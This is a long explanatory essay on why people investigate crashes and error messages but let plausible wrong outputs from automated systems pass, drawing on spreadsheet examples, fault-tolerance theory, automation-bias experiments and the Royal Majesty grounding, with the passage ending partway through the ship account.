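# Why people investigate crashes and overlook plausible wrong outputs in automated systems

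## Error signals, plausible outputs and the decision to check

Some failures of automated systems are much easier to notice than others. The people in charge look for the cause when a program stops, an alarm sounds or an error message appears in place of an answer, but they often use a wrong answer if it arrives in the usual format. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have looked at this contrast since the 1960s, at first mostly with pilots and autopilots. New cases have since come from accounting software, coding assistants and chatbots. The main questions are why people investigate the obvious failures and let the others pass, and whether they are wrong to do so.

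A single typing mistake in a spreadsheet can produce either a visible error or a plausible wrong total. Suppose four cells record the hours that four people worked on a job, 21 hours each, but somebody typed the last entry as "21 hrs", which Excel treats as text. If the user adds the cells with plus signs, the formula returns the error code #VALUE!. If she uses the SUM function, it returns 63 instead of the correct total, 84. Union County's *M365 Excel SUM function*, a help page from a local government in North Carolina, explains that the plus formula breaks on text, while SUM ignores the text and adds the remaining numbers.

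Her next step depends almost entirely on which formula she used. If it returns #VALUE!, she can't put that on an invoice, so she clicks through the cells, finds the "hrs", deletes it and has her total a minute later. If it returns 63, she puts that on the invoice, because it is a whole number of roughly the right size in the place where the total belongs. She might catch the error by doing the sum in her head if there are four cells, but not if there are four hundred.

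In *Excel, what's occurrin' 4*, an article for the accountants' institute ICAEW, Hurst (2025) describes a version that is harder to notice. The odd cell contains only 21, which someone entered as text by typing an apostrophe before it. Once Hurst has aligned it to the right, as Excel does with numbers, it looks exactly like its neighbours. SUM returns 63 again, but the plus formula now returns 84, because Excel converts digit-only text to a number when a formula calls for arithmetic. Excel normally marks the corner of such a cell to warn of a "Number Stored as Text", but users can turn off that warning, turn off all such warnings, or dismiss the marker on a single cell.

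### Forms of failure and the work of handling them

Those few cells can illustrate three forms of failure. #VALUE! is an explicit failure signal, which is any sign from a system that it has failed, such as a crash, an error message, a failed check or a disconnection alarm. The 63 is a plausible wrong output, an incorrect result that looks like a correct one and has nothing marking it as wrong. If the checking feature is running but does not mark the text cell, that is a missed alert, in which an automated monitor does not flag a problem that it should.

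Missed alerts and plausible wrong outputs both leave a person without a warning, but they differ in what she has to work with. After a missed alert, she has only the lack of a warning, and she has to remember that there may still be a problem. A plausible wrong output gives her a definite figure, which she can in principle compare with something else she knows. The distinction is less clear in practice. When Hurst's marker is working, it appears on the cell that holds the text, but the total, which may be a screen further down, is unmarked, so whether the user has had a warning depends on where she was looking.

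McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2013), in *Understanding human management of automation errors*, describe "error management" as a process of detecting, understanding and correcting errors. Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of research on how people detect failures, finds nearly the same steps in a 1976 paper by Curry and Gai, who called them detection, identification and corrective action. An error code alerts the user to an error and often helps her begin to understand it. With the 63, she has to do all three steps without help, and she can't explain or correct an error she hasn't noticed.

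The later steps can also go wrong on their own. Gawron describes a 1968 flight-simulator study by Vreuls and colleagues in which pilots responding to an autopilot failure sometimes misidentified the axis of control that had failed, disconnected the wrong axis, or disconnected the whole autopilot. A clear signal would not necessarily have prevented these errors. Curry and Gai attribute errors at every step to poor information or to a mismatch between the system and the operator's mental model, her idea of how it works. Someone who believes that SUM adds everything in its range has the wrong model, and she could look at the correct formula for a long time without seeing the problem.

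The form of the error signal may not explain why a failure was discovered late. McBride and colleagues systematically reviewed the influences on error management and sorted them into variables of the automation, the person and the task, plus "emergent" variables. The form of the signal is a property of the automation. A particular failure could also have gone unnoticed because the operator was busy, lacked relevant knowledge or had nothing to compare the output with.

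### Fail-stop and Byzantine failure

Computer engineers made a similar distinction because they wanted groups of machines to keep working when one broke. They found that how hard this is depends on how the machine breaks.

Failures are easy to handle in a fail-stop processor. *Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) defines it as one that halts automatically in response to any internal failure, before the effects of the failure become visible. *Byzantine Generals in Action* (Schneider) includes two more properties: other processors of the same type can detect that it has halted, and they can read the part of its storage that survives. The failure therefore harms no data, and the other processors can use the surviving storage to recover.

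The Byzantine failure is at the other extreme. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which considers components that give conflicting information to different parts of a system. It compares them to generals of the Byzantine army, camped around an enemy city, who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them may be traitors. *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (Schneider, 1990) gives a general definition, under which a component with a Byzantine failure can behave in any way at all, including maliciously. A processor that keeps sending wrong values therefore fits the definition even if no malice is involved.

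Schneider measures the difference in difficulty by the number of machines needed. Suppose a service must survive up to t failures and its copies all receive the same requests in the same order. If the copies are fail-stop, t + 1 are enough, because a fail-stop machine sends only correct outputs. After t of them halt, the survivor still has the right answer, and anyone can use it without checking. If the copies can fail in the Byzantine way, the service needs 2t + 1 and a majority vote, so that correct answers outnumber wrong ones. Surviving one failure therefore takes two machines if they are fail-stop and three if they can fail in the Byzantine way. Lamport and his co-authors showed that if the machines must also reach agreement by passing messages that a faulty one can falsify, more than two-thirds of them must work correctly, so tolerating one faulty machine takes at least four in total.

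The spreadsheet user normally has one copy. If she tries both formulas on Hurst's cells, she gets 63 and 84, so she knows something is wrong but not which figure to believe. Adding up the hours by hand gives her a third result to break the tie. Three SUM formulas would all have returned 63. This is a serious limit on the approach, because Schneider's arithmetic needs copies that fail independently, and people who "double-check" an output very often use the same tool and the same data.

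Halting also helps only if someone notices. An autopilot that goes dead has stopped, but without a caution light it is far from fail-stop, because the pilot may miss the failure. Pilots in the study by Vreuls and colleagues missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot went dead, compared with 5 of 216 in which it let the aircraft drift. They missed fewer failures when a caution light came on.

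Engineers can sometimes make a system stop with an error instead of producing a wrong output. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), a paper about testing programs written by AI models, describes an example from the researchers' own software, which limited the length of a language model's replies. Replies that reached the limit could be cut short without any error. This affected one arm of the experiment's main comparison, and the resulting effect looked overwhelming. Every mechanical check missed the defect, which was found by an independent, sceptical reader. The researchers then discarded the four affected results and reran what they could, and the effect weakened to p = 0.0625, which does not meet the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. They also changed the software to raise an error when a reply reaches the limit, but this check works only where the software has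 a declared limit. Elsewhere, replies could still be cut short without an error, though the researchers report no evidence that any were.

### Complacency and automation bias

Psychologists use the term automation complacency when people monitor an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants, so that they miss its failures or notice them late. Automation bias means letting an automated aid's advice, or the absence of an alert, replace one's own search for evidence. It leads to omission errors, in which a person fails to act on a problem because the aid did not report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the aid's wrong advice even though other available information contradicts it.

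If the user with the invoice never looks at the individual cells because no corner marker appeared, she commits an omission error. If the four timesheets on her desk add up to 84 and she bills 63 because that's what the screen shows, she commits a commission error. Without the timesheets or anything else to contradict the 63, billing that wrong figure isn't a commission error, because the definition requires that she had contradictory evidence and didn't use it.

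The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* describes complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays a central role. Complacency occurs when people are handling several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Both phenomena affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice doesn't remove complacency. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevent it.

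Despite these findings, a missed failure does not always indicate complacency. Complacency means monitoring a system less than its reliability warrants, so calling someone complacent requires a judgment about how much monitoring was warranted. A person who checks one output in fifty will sooner or later let a wrong one through, but if that was a sensible rate, she was unlucky rather than complacent. The judgment should rest on what a sensible person would have done in her place without knowing how it turned out.

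### How much a good appearance is worth

A worked example helps here. All of its numbers are invented. Suppose a system gives wrong outputs 2% of the time. Of its wrong outputs, 90% look fine to the person who receives them. Of its right outputs, 99% look fine, and the remaining 1% look odd although there is nothing the matter with them. In 10,000 outputs that comes to:

| | Looks fine | Looks odd | Total |
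|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 9,702 | 98 | 9,800 |
| Wrong | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Total | 9,882 | 118 | 10,000 |

The user has an output that looks fine and wants to know the chance that it's wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(wrong, given that it looks fine) = (0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.99) = 0.018 / 0.9882 ≈ 1.8%.

The counts in the table give the same result. Of the 9,882 outputs that look fine, 180 are wrong, so when she sees that an output looks fine, the chance that it is wrong falls only from 2% to 1.8%. An odd appearance is more informative, because 20 of the 118 odd-looking outputs are wrong. That is about 17%, more than eight times the original chance.

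The weakness of the good appearance comes from one number, the 90%. If only 10% of the wrong outputs looked fine, there would be 20 of them among 9,722 fine-looking outputs, and a good appearance would cut the chance of error from 2% to about 0.2%. On a system like that, going by looks is a perfectly decent policy. Somebody who learned the habit there and then moved to a system whose errors mostly look fine would be relying on evidence that had lost nearly all its value, and it would be hard for her to find out, since the errors that look fine are the ones she doesn't count. (Nothing in this calculation assumes that she misjudges what she sees. Processing fluency, the ease of taking something in, which people can mistake for a sign of truth, would be an additional problem.)

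### When a check pays

It doesn't follow from any of this that she should check. Whether an output is probably right and whether it is worth checking are different questions, and the second depends on costs. A simple rule is to check when

P(wrong) × P(the check finds the error) × loss > cost of the check.

The loss is the extra harm an error does if it gets through instead of being fixed now. Suppose that a check takes 10 minutes and finds 40% of the errors. For an output that looks fine, the chance that a check finds an error is 0.0182 × 0.40, or about 0.0073. She would need about 137 checks to catch one error, which would take about 1,370 minutes, or close to 23 hours. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if the loss from a missed error is greater than that much work. If the output is a draft of an internal memo, where a mistake would mean some embarrassment and half an hour of rewriting,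 she should send it without checking. If a mistake could injure somebody, she should check, and should probably look for a better check than one that misses 60% of errors.

An output that looks odd lowers the bar to about 150 minutes. An error message lowers it much further, because P(wrong) is now nearly 1. With the same 10-minute check, looking into the matter pays if the error would cost more than 25 minutes. And the check is rarely the same, because the message often gives the place to look. If that reduces the work to 5 minutes and raises the chance of finding the fault to 90%, the bar falls below 6 minutes. In the spreadsheet case there was hardly a decision to make at all, since the user had no total to put on her invoice until she fixed the cell. (This holds for messages that usually mean something. A long run of false or trivial warnings pushes P(wrong) back down and people stop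 responding, which is the cry-wolf effect.)

So an unbiased person who applied the rule perfectly would investigate almost every error message and accept most plausible outputs without checking them. An observer would find it hard to distinguish her from someone who is careless whenever there is no error message. The fact that people investigate crashes and overlook plausible errors is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that they are irrational.

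People seem to reason a little like this. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), twelve regular users of generative AI said that they checked less when the stakes were low, when time was short or when the tool had been doing well, and that a visible failure could start them checking again. Stakes, time and past success correspond to the loss, the cost and P(wrong). But some of them also said that they hadn't noticed their checking lapse until later, which suggests that the lapse wasn't a deliberate calculation.

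The rule is easy to misapply, mostly in ways that make checking look less worthwhile than it is. It treats each output as a separate event, but a faulty formula stays faulty until someone fixes it. If the wrong total wastes only an hour each time and the sheet runs every week, the loss passes 1,370 minutes in the twenty-third week. Losses from a crash seldom add up like that, because people stop and repair it. The relevant loss from a silent fault is all the damage it will do before someone finds it, which the user can't see when deciding whether to check.

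The 2% error rate was given in the example, but in practice people estimate it from the errors they have found, and someone who has stopped looking finds very few. Suppose an update raises the true rate to 10% and leaves the other numbers unchanged. An output that looks fine is now wrong about 9% of the time, and the threshold for a 10-minute check falls from 1,370 minutes to about 270. She will keep using the old figure unless she checks a few outputs that didn't seem worth checking. This is a reason to do spot checks even when the rule doesn't justify checking any individual output, because they provide information about the system as well as the output.

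Passing a check is also weaker evidence that an output is correct than people tend to think. If the check that catches 40% of errors is run on all 9,882 outputs that look fine, it finds 72 of the 180 errors. The other 108 remain among the 9,810 outputs that pass, so about 1.1% of those outputs are wrong. Repeating the check may not help at all if it misses the same errors for the same reasons.

Finally, the loss in the formula may fall on someone else. The person deciding whether to spend ten minutes checking counts that time in full, but a customer or patient may bear the consequences of an error. Her decision can therefore be sensible given her own losses and still be a bad one when everyone's losses are counted.

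Not checking can therefore be reasonable, even when the output turns out to be wrong. An operator who accepted a false position or a false balance may have been complacent, or may have made a reasonable decision that had a bad result. To tell which, an investigator has to consider what she could have known beforehand: how often the system was wrong, how much effort a check would have taken and what it might have found, and how much harm an error could do.

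## Laboratory experiments with missed alerts, missing advice and wrong advice

After an accident, investigators can rarely establish how often a system had been wrong before, or how much time and effort a check would have taken. In a laboratory, experimenters control both. They decide how often the automation fails, whether anything on the screen reveals the failure, and what else the operator has to do at the time. They can also present the same events to a second group that has no automation. Most participants have been students with little practice, so the differences between groups are better evidence than the percentages below, which don't carry over to airline pilots or accountants.

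### A monitor that misses faults

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which a total of 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer. The participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and switched pumps on and off to move fuel between tanks. An automatic monitor checked the gauges for faults, and participants had to step in only when it missed one.

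*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) contains what seems to be an earlier, detailed account of the first experiment, with 24 participants. Four gauges showed temperature and pressure, and a fault pushed a pointer away from the middle of its scale. If the monitor caught the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected the gauge within four seconds. If the monitor missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on. The participant then had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key before the gauge reset itself.

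This is a missed alert, but the green light makes it slightly worse than silence because a false "OK" is also a small, plausible wrong output. The participant could still see the actual state by looking at the pointers.

Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. The monitor caught 14 faults per block (87.5%) for some participants and 9 (56.25%) for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two rates. The experimenters expected participants to do worse when the monitor's detection rate stayed constant. They took the idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and that routine then reinforces this view.

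The 2010 review of complacency and automation bias reports that, on average, people whose monitor had constant reliability detected 33% of the faults it missed, while people whose monitor varied in reliability detected 82%. In the 1992 account, the groups did not differ reliably in the first ten minutes, but the variable group's detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block while the constant group's stayed low. When the experimenters switched the monitor off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still detected fewer faults than the variable group.

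When Parasuraman and his co-authors removed the steering and fuel tasks, leaving only the gauges to watch, people detected about 97% of the faults, and it no longer mattered whether the monitor's reliability varied. Each fault looked the same in all these conditions, but detection ranged from a third of the faults to nearly all of them, depending on what else people were doing and how the monitor had behaved earlier. So the form of the signal can't fully explain why people miss things.

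A small change in behaviour could produce the large gap between the two averages, 33% and 82%. Suppose, as a rough model, that a participant glances at the gauges at regular intervals and always recognises a displaced pointer when she does. Since a fault lasts ten seconds, she would catch a third of the faults by glancing every 30 seconds and about 83% by glancing every 12 seconds, which is close to the two averages.

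The results differ again when the person and monitor are assessed together. The figures in the table come from applying the average detection rates to the sixteen faults in a block, assuming that both constant groups detected 33%.

| Monitor | Faults it catches | Faults it misses | Of these, the participant catches | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 87.5% | 14 | 2 | 0.7 | 14.7 (92%) |
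| Constant, 56.25% | 9 | 7 | 2.3 | 11.3 (71%) |
| Variable, on average | 11.5 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 15.2 (95%) |

On these figures, people did slightly better with a monitor that caught 72% of faults on average than with one that consistently caught 87.5%. A monitor's own hit rate is therefore a poor guide to how many faults both it and its operator will miss, though this is not a good reason to buy the worse monitor.

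Two features of the experiment limit its conclusions. The experimenters warned participants that the monitor was not completely reliable, but also told them to focus on the steering and the fuel because the gauges were automated, so participants who neglected the gauges were partly following instructions. Every fault also disappeared after ten seconds, so the experiment can't show whether people who missed one would have noticed it after a minute or not at all, which matters in an accident.

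Real monitors also fail far less often than twice in ten minutes, so Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) used a single failure per session. Fewer people caught it when they had other tasks to do at the same time, or when it came near the end of the session rather than the start.

In an earlier experiment, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had people watch a simulated air traffic display for possible collisions, some of them with an automated aid that failed twice. Those with the aid detected the failures about as well as those without it. But the participants had no other task, and the 97% in the gauges-only condition suggests that this is why the aid had no clear effect.

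### Unannounced events and false instructions

A participant who misses a fault while using automation might have missed it anyway because she was busy. Linda Skitka, a psychologist who worked with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center on a series of these studies, tested this possibility. *Automation*, her final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew eight short simulated flights. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone and reported each waypoint they passed on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The other half had only the gauges and the map.

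Of the 100 events in the flights, the aid failed to announce six, which gave six chances for an omission error. On six others, it gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges or the map, which gave six chances for a commission error. Skitka told the students with the aid that it could be wrong in both ways, and that the gauges and map were always right. The correct information was on the same screen, so these students had much more information for spotting an error than the spreadsheet user whose text cell looks like a number.

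Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, and students with it missed 2.44. The report gives this as 97% correct against 65%, but missing 2.44 out of six is 59% correct, which matches the totals elsewhere in the report. The false instructions caused more errors. Students followed an average of 3.92 out of six, with nearly a quarter following all six and one following none.

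Students still did better overall with the aid, responding correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, compared with 83.68 without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the aid worked and about 6 fewer right on the 12 where it failed. If those rates stayed the same and every event mattered equally, the aid would stop being a net benefit once it failed on about one event in five. Neither condition is likely to hold outside a laboratory, where a missed engine fire is much more serious than a missed waypoint, but the calculation shows why it can be reasonable to install an aid that causes errors.

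On average, the students underrated the aid they relied on. They thought that it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when both figures were 94%. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints tended to make more errors (the correlations were 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors). Apparently, people can leave a job to an aid even when they believe it is wrong about one time in five.

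In a second experiment, Skitka had 48 students work alone and 96 work in pairs, with both members of each pair responsible for monitoring. The pairs made no fewer omission or commission errors than the students working alone. Across the whole experiment, participants averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, which often took their attention away from monitoring, but real co-pilots have other work too.

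Pilots also make commission errors. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues in which an engine caught fire and an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the other engine. Although cockpit indicators contradicted this advice, 75% of the pilots with the automated checklist shut down the good engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist.

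The 25% matters because it means that a fair number of pilots would have chosen the wrong engine without a computer's advice. The case also doesn't fit neatly into a contrast between loud failures and quiet ones, because the pilots knew they had a fire and were already trying to work out which engine to shut down when they received the wrong advice.

### Advice that disappears and advice that is wrong

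Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, directly compared the two situations that matter most here, an aid that visibly stops helping and an aid that continues with a wrong answer. None of the experiments above did this. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated environmental control process. A control group worked without help, and the others had an aid that gave correct advice for several trials before failing for the first time. When it failed, one group received no advice and the other received wrong advice.

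Both groups had learned to rely on the same faultless aid, and neither had reason to expect the failure. Earlier comparisons of missing and wrong advice had not controlled for participants' expectations. People who have already seen an aid give bad advice watch for more of it, so a difference in how they respond to the two failures might only reflect which one they expected.

While the aid worked, it made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced workload. When the advice disappeared, people took longer and became modestly less accurate, but when the advice was wrong, their accuracy fell much further. This is about the closest the classical experiments come to comparing crashes with plausible wrong outputs, and the result is in the expected direction.

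When the advice disappears, the operator is left without an answer, much as the spreadsheet user was left without a total when the cell showed #VALUE!, although the blank space doesn't state that the aid has failed. She has to go back to the readings and work out the fault herself, which takes time and fits the longer delay. The group with wrong advice already had an answer they could use.

The participants had some reason to rely on the aid. They had just watched it get everything right, and under the rule for when checking is worthwhile, a run of successes is a reason to check less. But it is a weaker reason than it feels, because an aid that was wrong 26% of the time would still be right ten times in a row about once in twenty attempts. The participants presumably also assumed that researchers would not give them a broken tool, and that assumption probably contributed more to their trust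 than ten correct trials could.

Losing advice can also harm performance. In the process-control experiment in *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance* (2014), participants handled several routine faults with a diagnostic aid, which then failed just as another fault occurred. They diagnosed and managed that fault significantly worse. People who see an aid fail know they must work without it, but by then they may be out of practice or have lost track of what the system is doing.

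*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes an experiment that combined wrong guidance with a missed alert. The task was to move a simulated robotic arm past obstacles to a target. One group steered by hand. A second group also steered, but with an orange line on the screen that showed the correct path. For a third group, an autopilot followed the line. After training and six faultless trials, the researchers fed the system wrong coordinates, so the orange line led into a table, and the alarm that should have warned of an approaching hazard also failed.

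The people who only watched the autopilot did best while everything worked but handled the wrong line worst. The people who steered along the line had gained something from it on the normal trials and lost very little when it was wrong. Both groups saw the same misleading line, and neither had an alarm. The groups differed in whether the person or the autopilot was moving the arm, so here again the harm done by a wrong output depended on what the operator was doing when it appeared.

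There is also evidence that people learn about missed alarms and wrong advice separately. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 participants with an aid that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some participants experienced missed alarms during training, while the others only heard that failures might occur. Experiencing missed alarms made participants more careful about the alarm function and reduced their omission errors, but it did not affect their trust in the diagnoses or their commission errors.

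Twenty-four people is a small sample for a finding of no effect, but the result makes sense. People who have learned that an alarm can miss a problem know to check the system when the alarm is silent. That experience gives them no reason to doubt a diagnosis shown when the alarm does sound.

### Why people follow wrong advice

People may make commission errors because they never look at the evidence. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, could test this explanation because their simulation recorded what participants looked at. Participants supervised the life-support system of a remote space capsule, which controlled oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. When something broke, an automated aid displayed a diagnosis. Participants had to click on each relevant reading to see it, and it then stayed visible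 for ten seconds. They could confirm or refute most diagnoses with two to four specific readings.

Earlier experiments with much the same task had produced very different rates of commission errors. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one and 75% in another. In both, the people who followed it had generally not opened the readings they needed. Only a minority of those who had opened all of them followed the wrong diagnosis.

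So most of these errors resemble the missed gauges, because people had stopped looking and saw no contradiction to resolve. But a minority had opened every necessary reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues suggest that some of them may have noticed the contradiction and decided that the aid was more likely to be right. Others may have opened the readings out of habit without taking in what they showed, which the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing".

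These people look the same in the click record because each of them opened the right readings and then sent the wrong repair order. A log that shows an operator opened a screen is therefore not enough to show that she checked it carefully, since she may not have read it.

Looking without seeing is also hard to classify as either of the two forms of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe. They call the bias *weak* when a person follows an aid without consulting the evidence against it, and *strong* when she follows it despite being aware of that evidence. They connect the weak form with negligence and the strong form with surrendering judgment to the machine. A person who opens the right readings but fails to register them has consulted the evidence without becoming aware of it, so she is neither negligent in the usual sense nor deferring to the aid over something she knew.

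Lack of time and competing tasks explain much of this, but apparently not all of it. Removing the other tasks nearly eliminated missed gauge faults, but errors caused by wrong advice are harder to eliminate. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in people with only one task, such as looking for cancer on medical images or interpreting electrocardiograms. They also cite a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which wrong suggestions from a computer made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

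Part of the reason may be that these outputs are hard to check. A shadow on a mammogram is harder to judge than a displaced pointer, and a radiologist who is unsure has some reason to give weight to a second opinion, even a machine's. Her error then comes partly from the difficulty of reading the image and partly from deferring to the machine, and these studies don't cleanly separate the two.

The operator may also have nothing to check the advice against. Wickens describes an experiment in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that suggested how to keep two aircraft apart. The aid's first failure was a suggestion that sent one of the aircraft towards a third. Everyone had a radar display that showed the traffic from above and gave little sense of height, and half also had a side view that showed altitude. When the aid first failed, the group with only the radar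 did badly, and the group with the side view did much better. Both groups received the same suggestion, but the radar-only group had very little information that could have contradicted it.

### Breakdowns that operators cannot overlook

People often cope poorly with automation failures even when the failures are obvious, so silence isn't the only problem. They seem to cope less well the more the automation had been doing for them. Wickens, who compares this to a taller tree falling harder, bases the claim on a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of separate studies) that he carried out with three colleagues.

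It covers 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. An aid that only displays information has a low degree of automation, one that recommends an action has a higher degree, and one that carries out the action has a higher degree still. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by how well people performed, then used Kendall's tau to measure how far the two rankings agreed. Tau is +1 if more automation always went with better performance and −1 if it always went with worse performance.

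The average was +0.51 across 16 experiments while the automation worked, and −0.34 across nine experiments after it broke down completely and people had to do the job by hand again. The ranking method is crude because it counts any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie, however large. Nine experiments is also a small number. Still, the direction matches the prediction from the tree comparison, and the effect was stronger in experiments that moved from aids that analyse a situation to aids that choose what to do about it.

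This result shows that a clear failure signal has limited benefit. Wrong advice can't explain poor performance after a complete breakdown, because the system is no longer giving any. People who have not been choosing actions themselves may instead perform poorly because they have lost track of the system's state or because their skills have faded. The meta-analysis found some loss of awareness at higher degrees of automation, but Wickens calls the effect weak and notes that this kind of correlation does not establish the cause.

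Manzey and colleagues found a more mixed pattern in their first experiment, with 56 engineering students. One version of their aid only diagnosed the fault, another also recommended actions, and the most automated version carried out the repair once the student approved it. Only this last version made the students worse at taking over by hand. Commission errors did not depend on how much the aid did.

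Other experiments gave different results on that last point. Manzey and colleagues describe one by Sarter and Schroeder, published in 2001, in which pilots dealt with ice on the aircraft. One aid told them where the ice was, and another also told them what to do. Pilots did worse with either aid when it was wrong, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movement that something didn't fit. The aid that recommended an action did more harm. An explicit recommendation saves the most thought when it is right, which may also make people less likely to think for themselves when it is wrong. The space-capsule results suggest that a diagnosis alone can sometimes have that effect.

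### Whether "complacency" explains the errors

Some safety researchers object to terms such as "complacency". Sidney Dekker and colleagues have argued that it is a folk label, which names what happened but only seems to explain it. An analyst concludes that a pilot was complacent because he missed a failure, then uses complacency to explain why he missed it. Because this reasoning is circular, no observation could show that the explanation was wrong.

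The early definitions of complacency deserve this criticism. Parasuraman and colleagues admitted in 1992 that the term was "poorly defined". They quoted the coding manual for NASA's collection of aviation incident reports, which defined complacency as a form of self-satisfaction that may make people less vigilant. An analyst can't observe self-satisfaction in an incident report and can only infer it from the outcome.

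The experiments are less open to the criticism that complacency is an empty concept, because they define it by what people do and test predictions that can fail. Parasuraman's group predicted in advance that people would detect fewer failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. The effect disappeared when monitoring the gauges was the only task, and Thackray and Touchstone had not clearly found it in earlier work.

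But this defence of the word "complacency" covers only people's behaviour. It doesn't show that the people who missed the gauges felt satisfied with the system or with themselves. Skitka's students thought their aid was less reliable than it was and still made the errors, which is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of the word. "Complacency" is usable as a name for looking too little, but not as an explanation for it.

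Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure doesn't prove that someone monitored too little, because even an ideal monitor with several things to watch will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault occurs.

A participant would have to look at the gauges at least every ten seconds, or 60 times in a block, to be certain of catching every ten-second fault. With the better monitor, she would find only two faults this way, and each look would take her eyes off the steering, which the experimenters had told her to concentrate on. A look every 30 seconds may have been the right compromise, but we can't know because the experimenters hadn't told her how much a missed fault mattered compared with poor steering.

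In the 1992 study, one constant group had two unannounced faults to find in each block and the other had seven. If people were adjusting their attention sensibly, the second group should have checked more often and caught a larger share. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups, so at least one was probably checking too often or too rarely. This evidence is weak, because these were two subgroups within a sample of 24 and the study could easily have missed a real difference.

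The space-capsule task answers the objection more directly because its standard for checking doesn't depend on the outcome. Verifying a diagnosis requires particular readings, and the click record shows whether the participant opened them. Researchers can therefore tell when someone has accepted a diagnosis without verifying it, even when the diagnosis is correct.

Even so, the standard defines a full check without establishing whether one was worth making. A wrong repair order in the simulation wasted the 60 seconds the repair took, and the participant had to control part of the system by hand during that time. Suppose opening and comparing the readings took 15 seconds, an invented figure. Checking would then save time on average only if the aid was wrong more than a quarter of the time. In a real capsule, the crew would also lose air, so the operator should check every time. The students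 in Manzey's first experiment received €70 for completing the study.

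## A ship that lost GPS unnoticed and an aircraft whose autopilot disconnected

Ship and aircraft crews depend on their automation for their lives, unlike participants in an experiment. In 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* lost its satellite position an hour out of Bermuda. None of its officers noticed before the ship ran aground the following night. In 2009, the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic with a loud alarm. The pilots reacted at once but never worked out what was happening to the aircraft, which hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later.

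### How the ship lost its position

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) joined the Coast Guard's inquiry into the grounding, and its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), follows the voyage almost minute by minute. The ship left St. George's at about noon on 9 June with 1,509 people aboard, bound for Boston, 677 nautical miles away. At about 12:30, the navigator compared the GPS position with that from Loran-C, an older system that uses radio stations on land. They agreed to within about a mile. This was the right check for a GPS fault, but the ship didn't lose GPS until about twenty minutes later.

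At 12:52, the antenna cable came far enough out of its connector to cut off the satellite signal. The signal returned at 13:09 and disappeared for good less than three minutes later. The cable ran across the roof of the bridge, where people could trip over it, but the NTSB could not determine what had pulled it loose.

Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position from its last known position, its gyrocompass heading and the speed measured by its speed log. The receiver kept displaying latitude and longitude in the same format as before, but the estimates did not account for wind and current pushing the ship sideways.

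The receiver signaled the change. It chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch alarm, and its small screen showed the letters SOL (no valid satellite solution) and DR (dead reckoning) for the rest of the voyage. It also marked the data it sent to the autopilot as invalid and closed a switch that could have triggered a loud external alarm, but no one had connected one. The receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, so the officer on watch probably couldn't hear the chirp or read the letters from his seat.

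The autopilot didn't check the mark. Its manufacturer, STN Atlas, had assumed that a GPS receiver without satellites would send blank fields, stop transmitting or repeat the same position. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had assumed that any device using the data would check whether it was valid. The autopilot therefore treated the estimates as satellite positions and steered by them. The radar map showed the ship on its planned track while the wind and sea pushed it west-southwest.

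The autopilot also checked the receiver's position against its own dead-reckoning position and sounded a loud alarm if the two differed by more than 200 metres. But the autopilot and the receiver now used the same gyrocompass and speed log, so their positions agreed however far the ship drifted.

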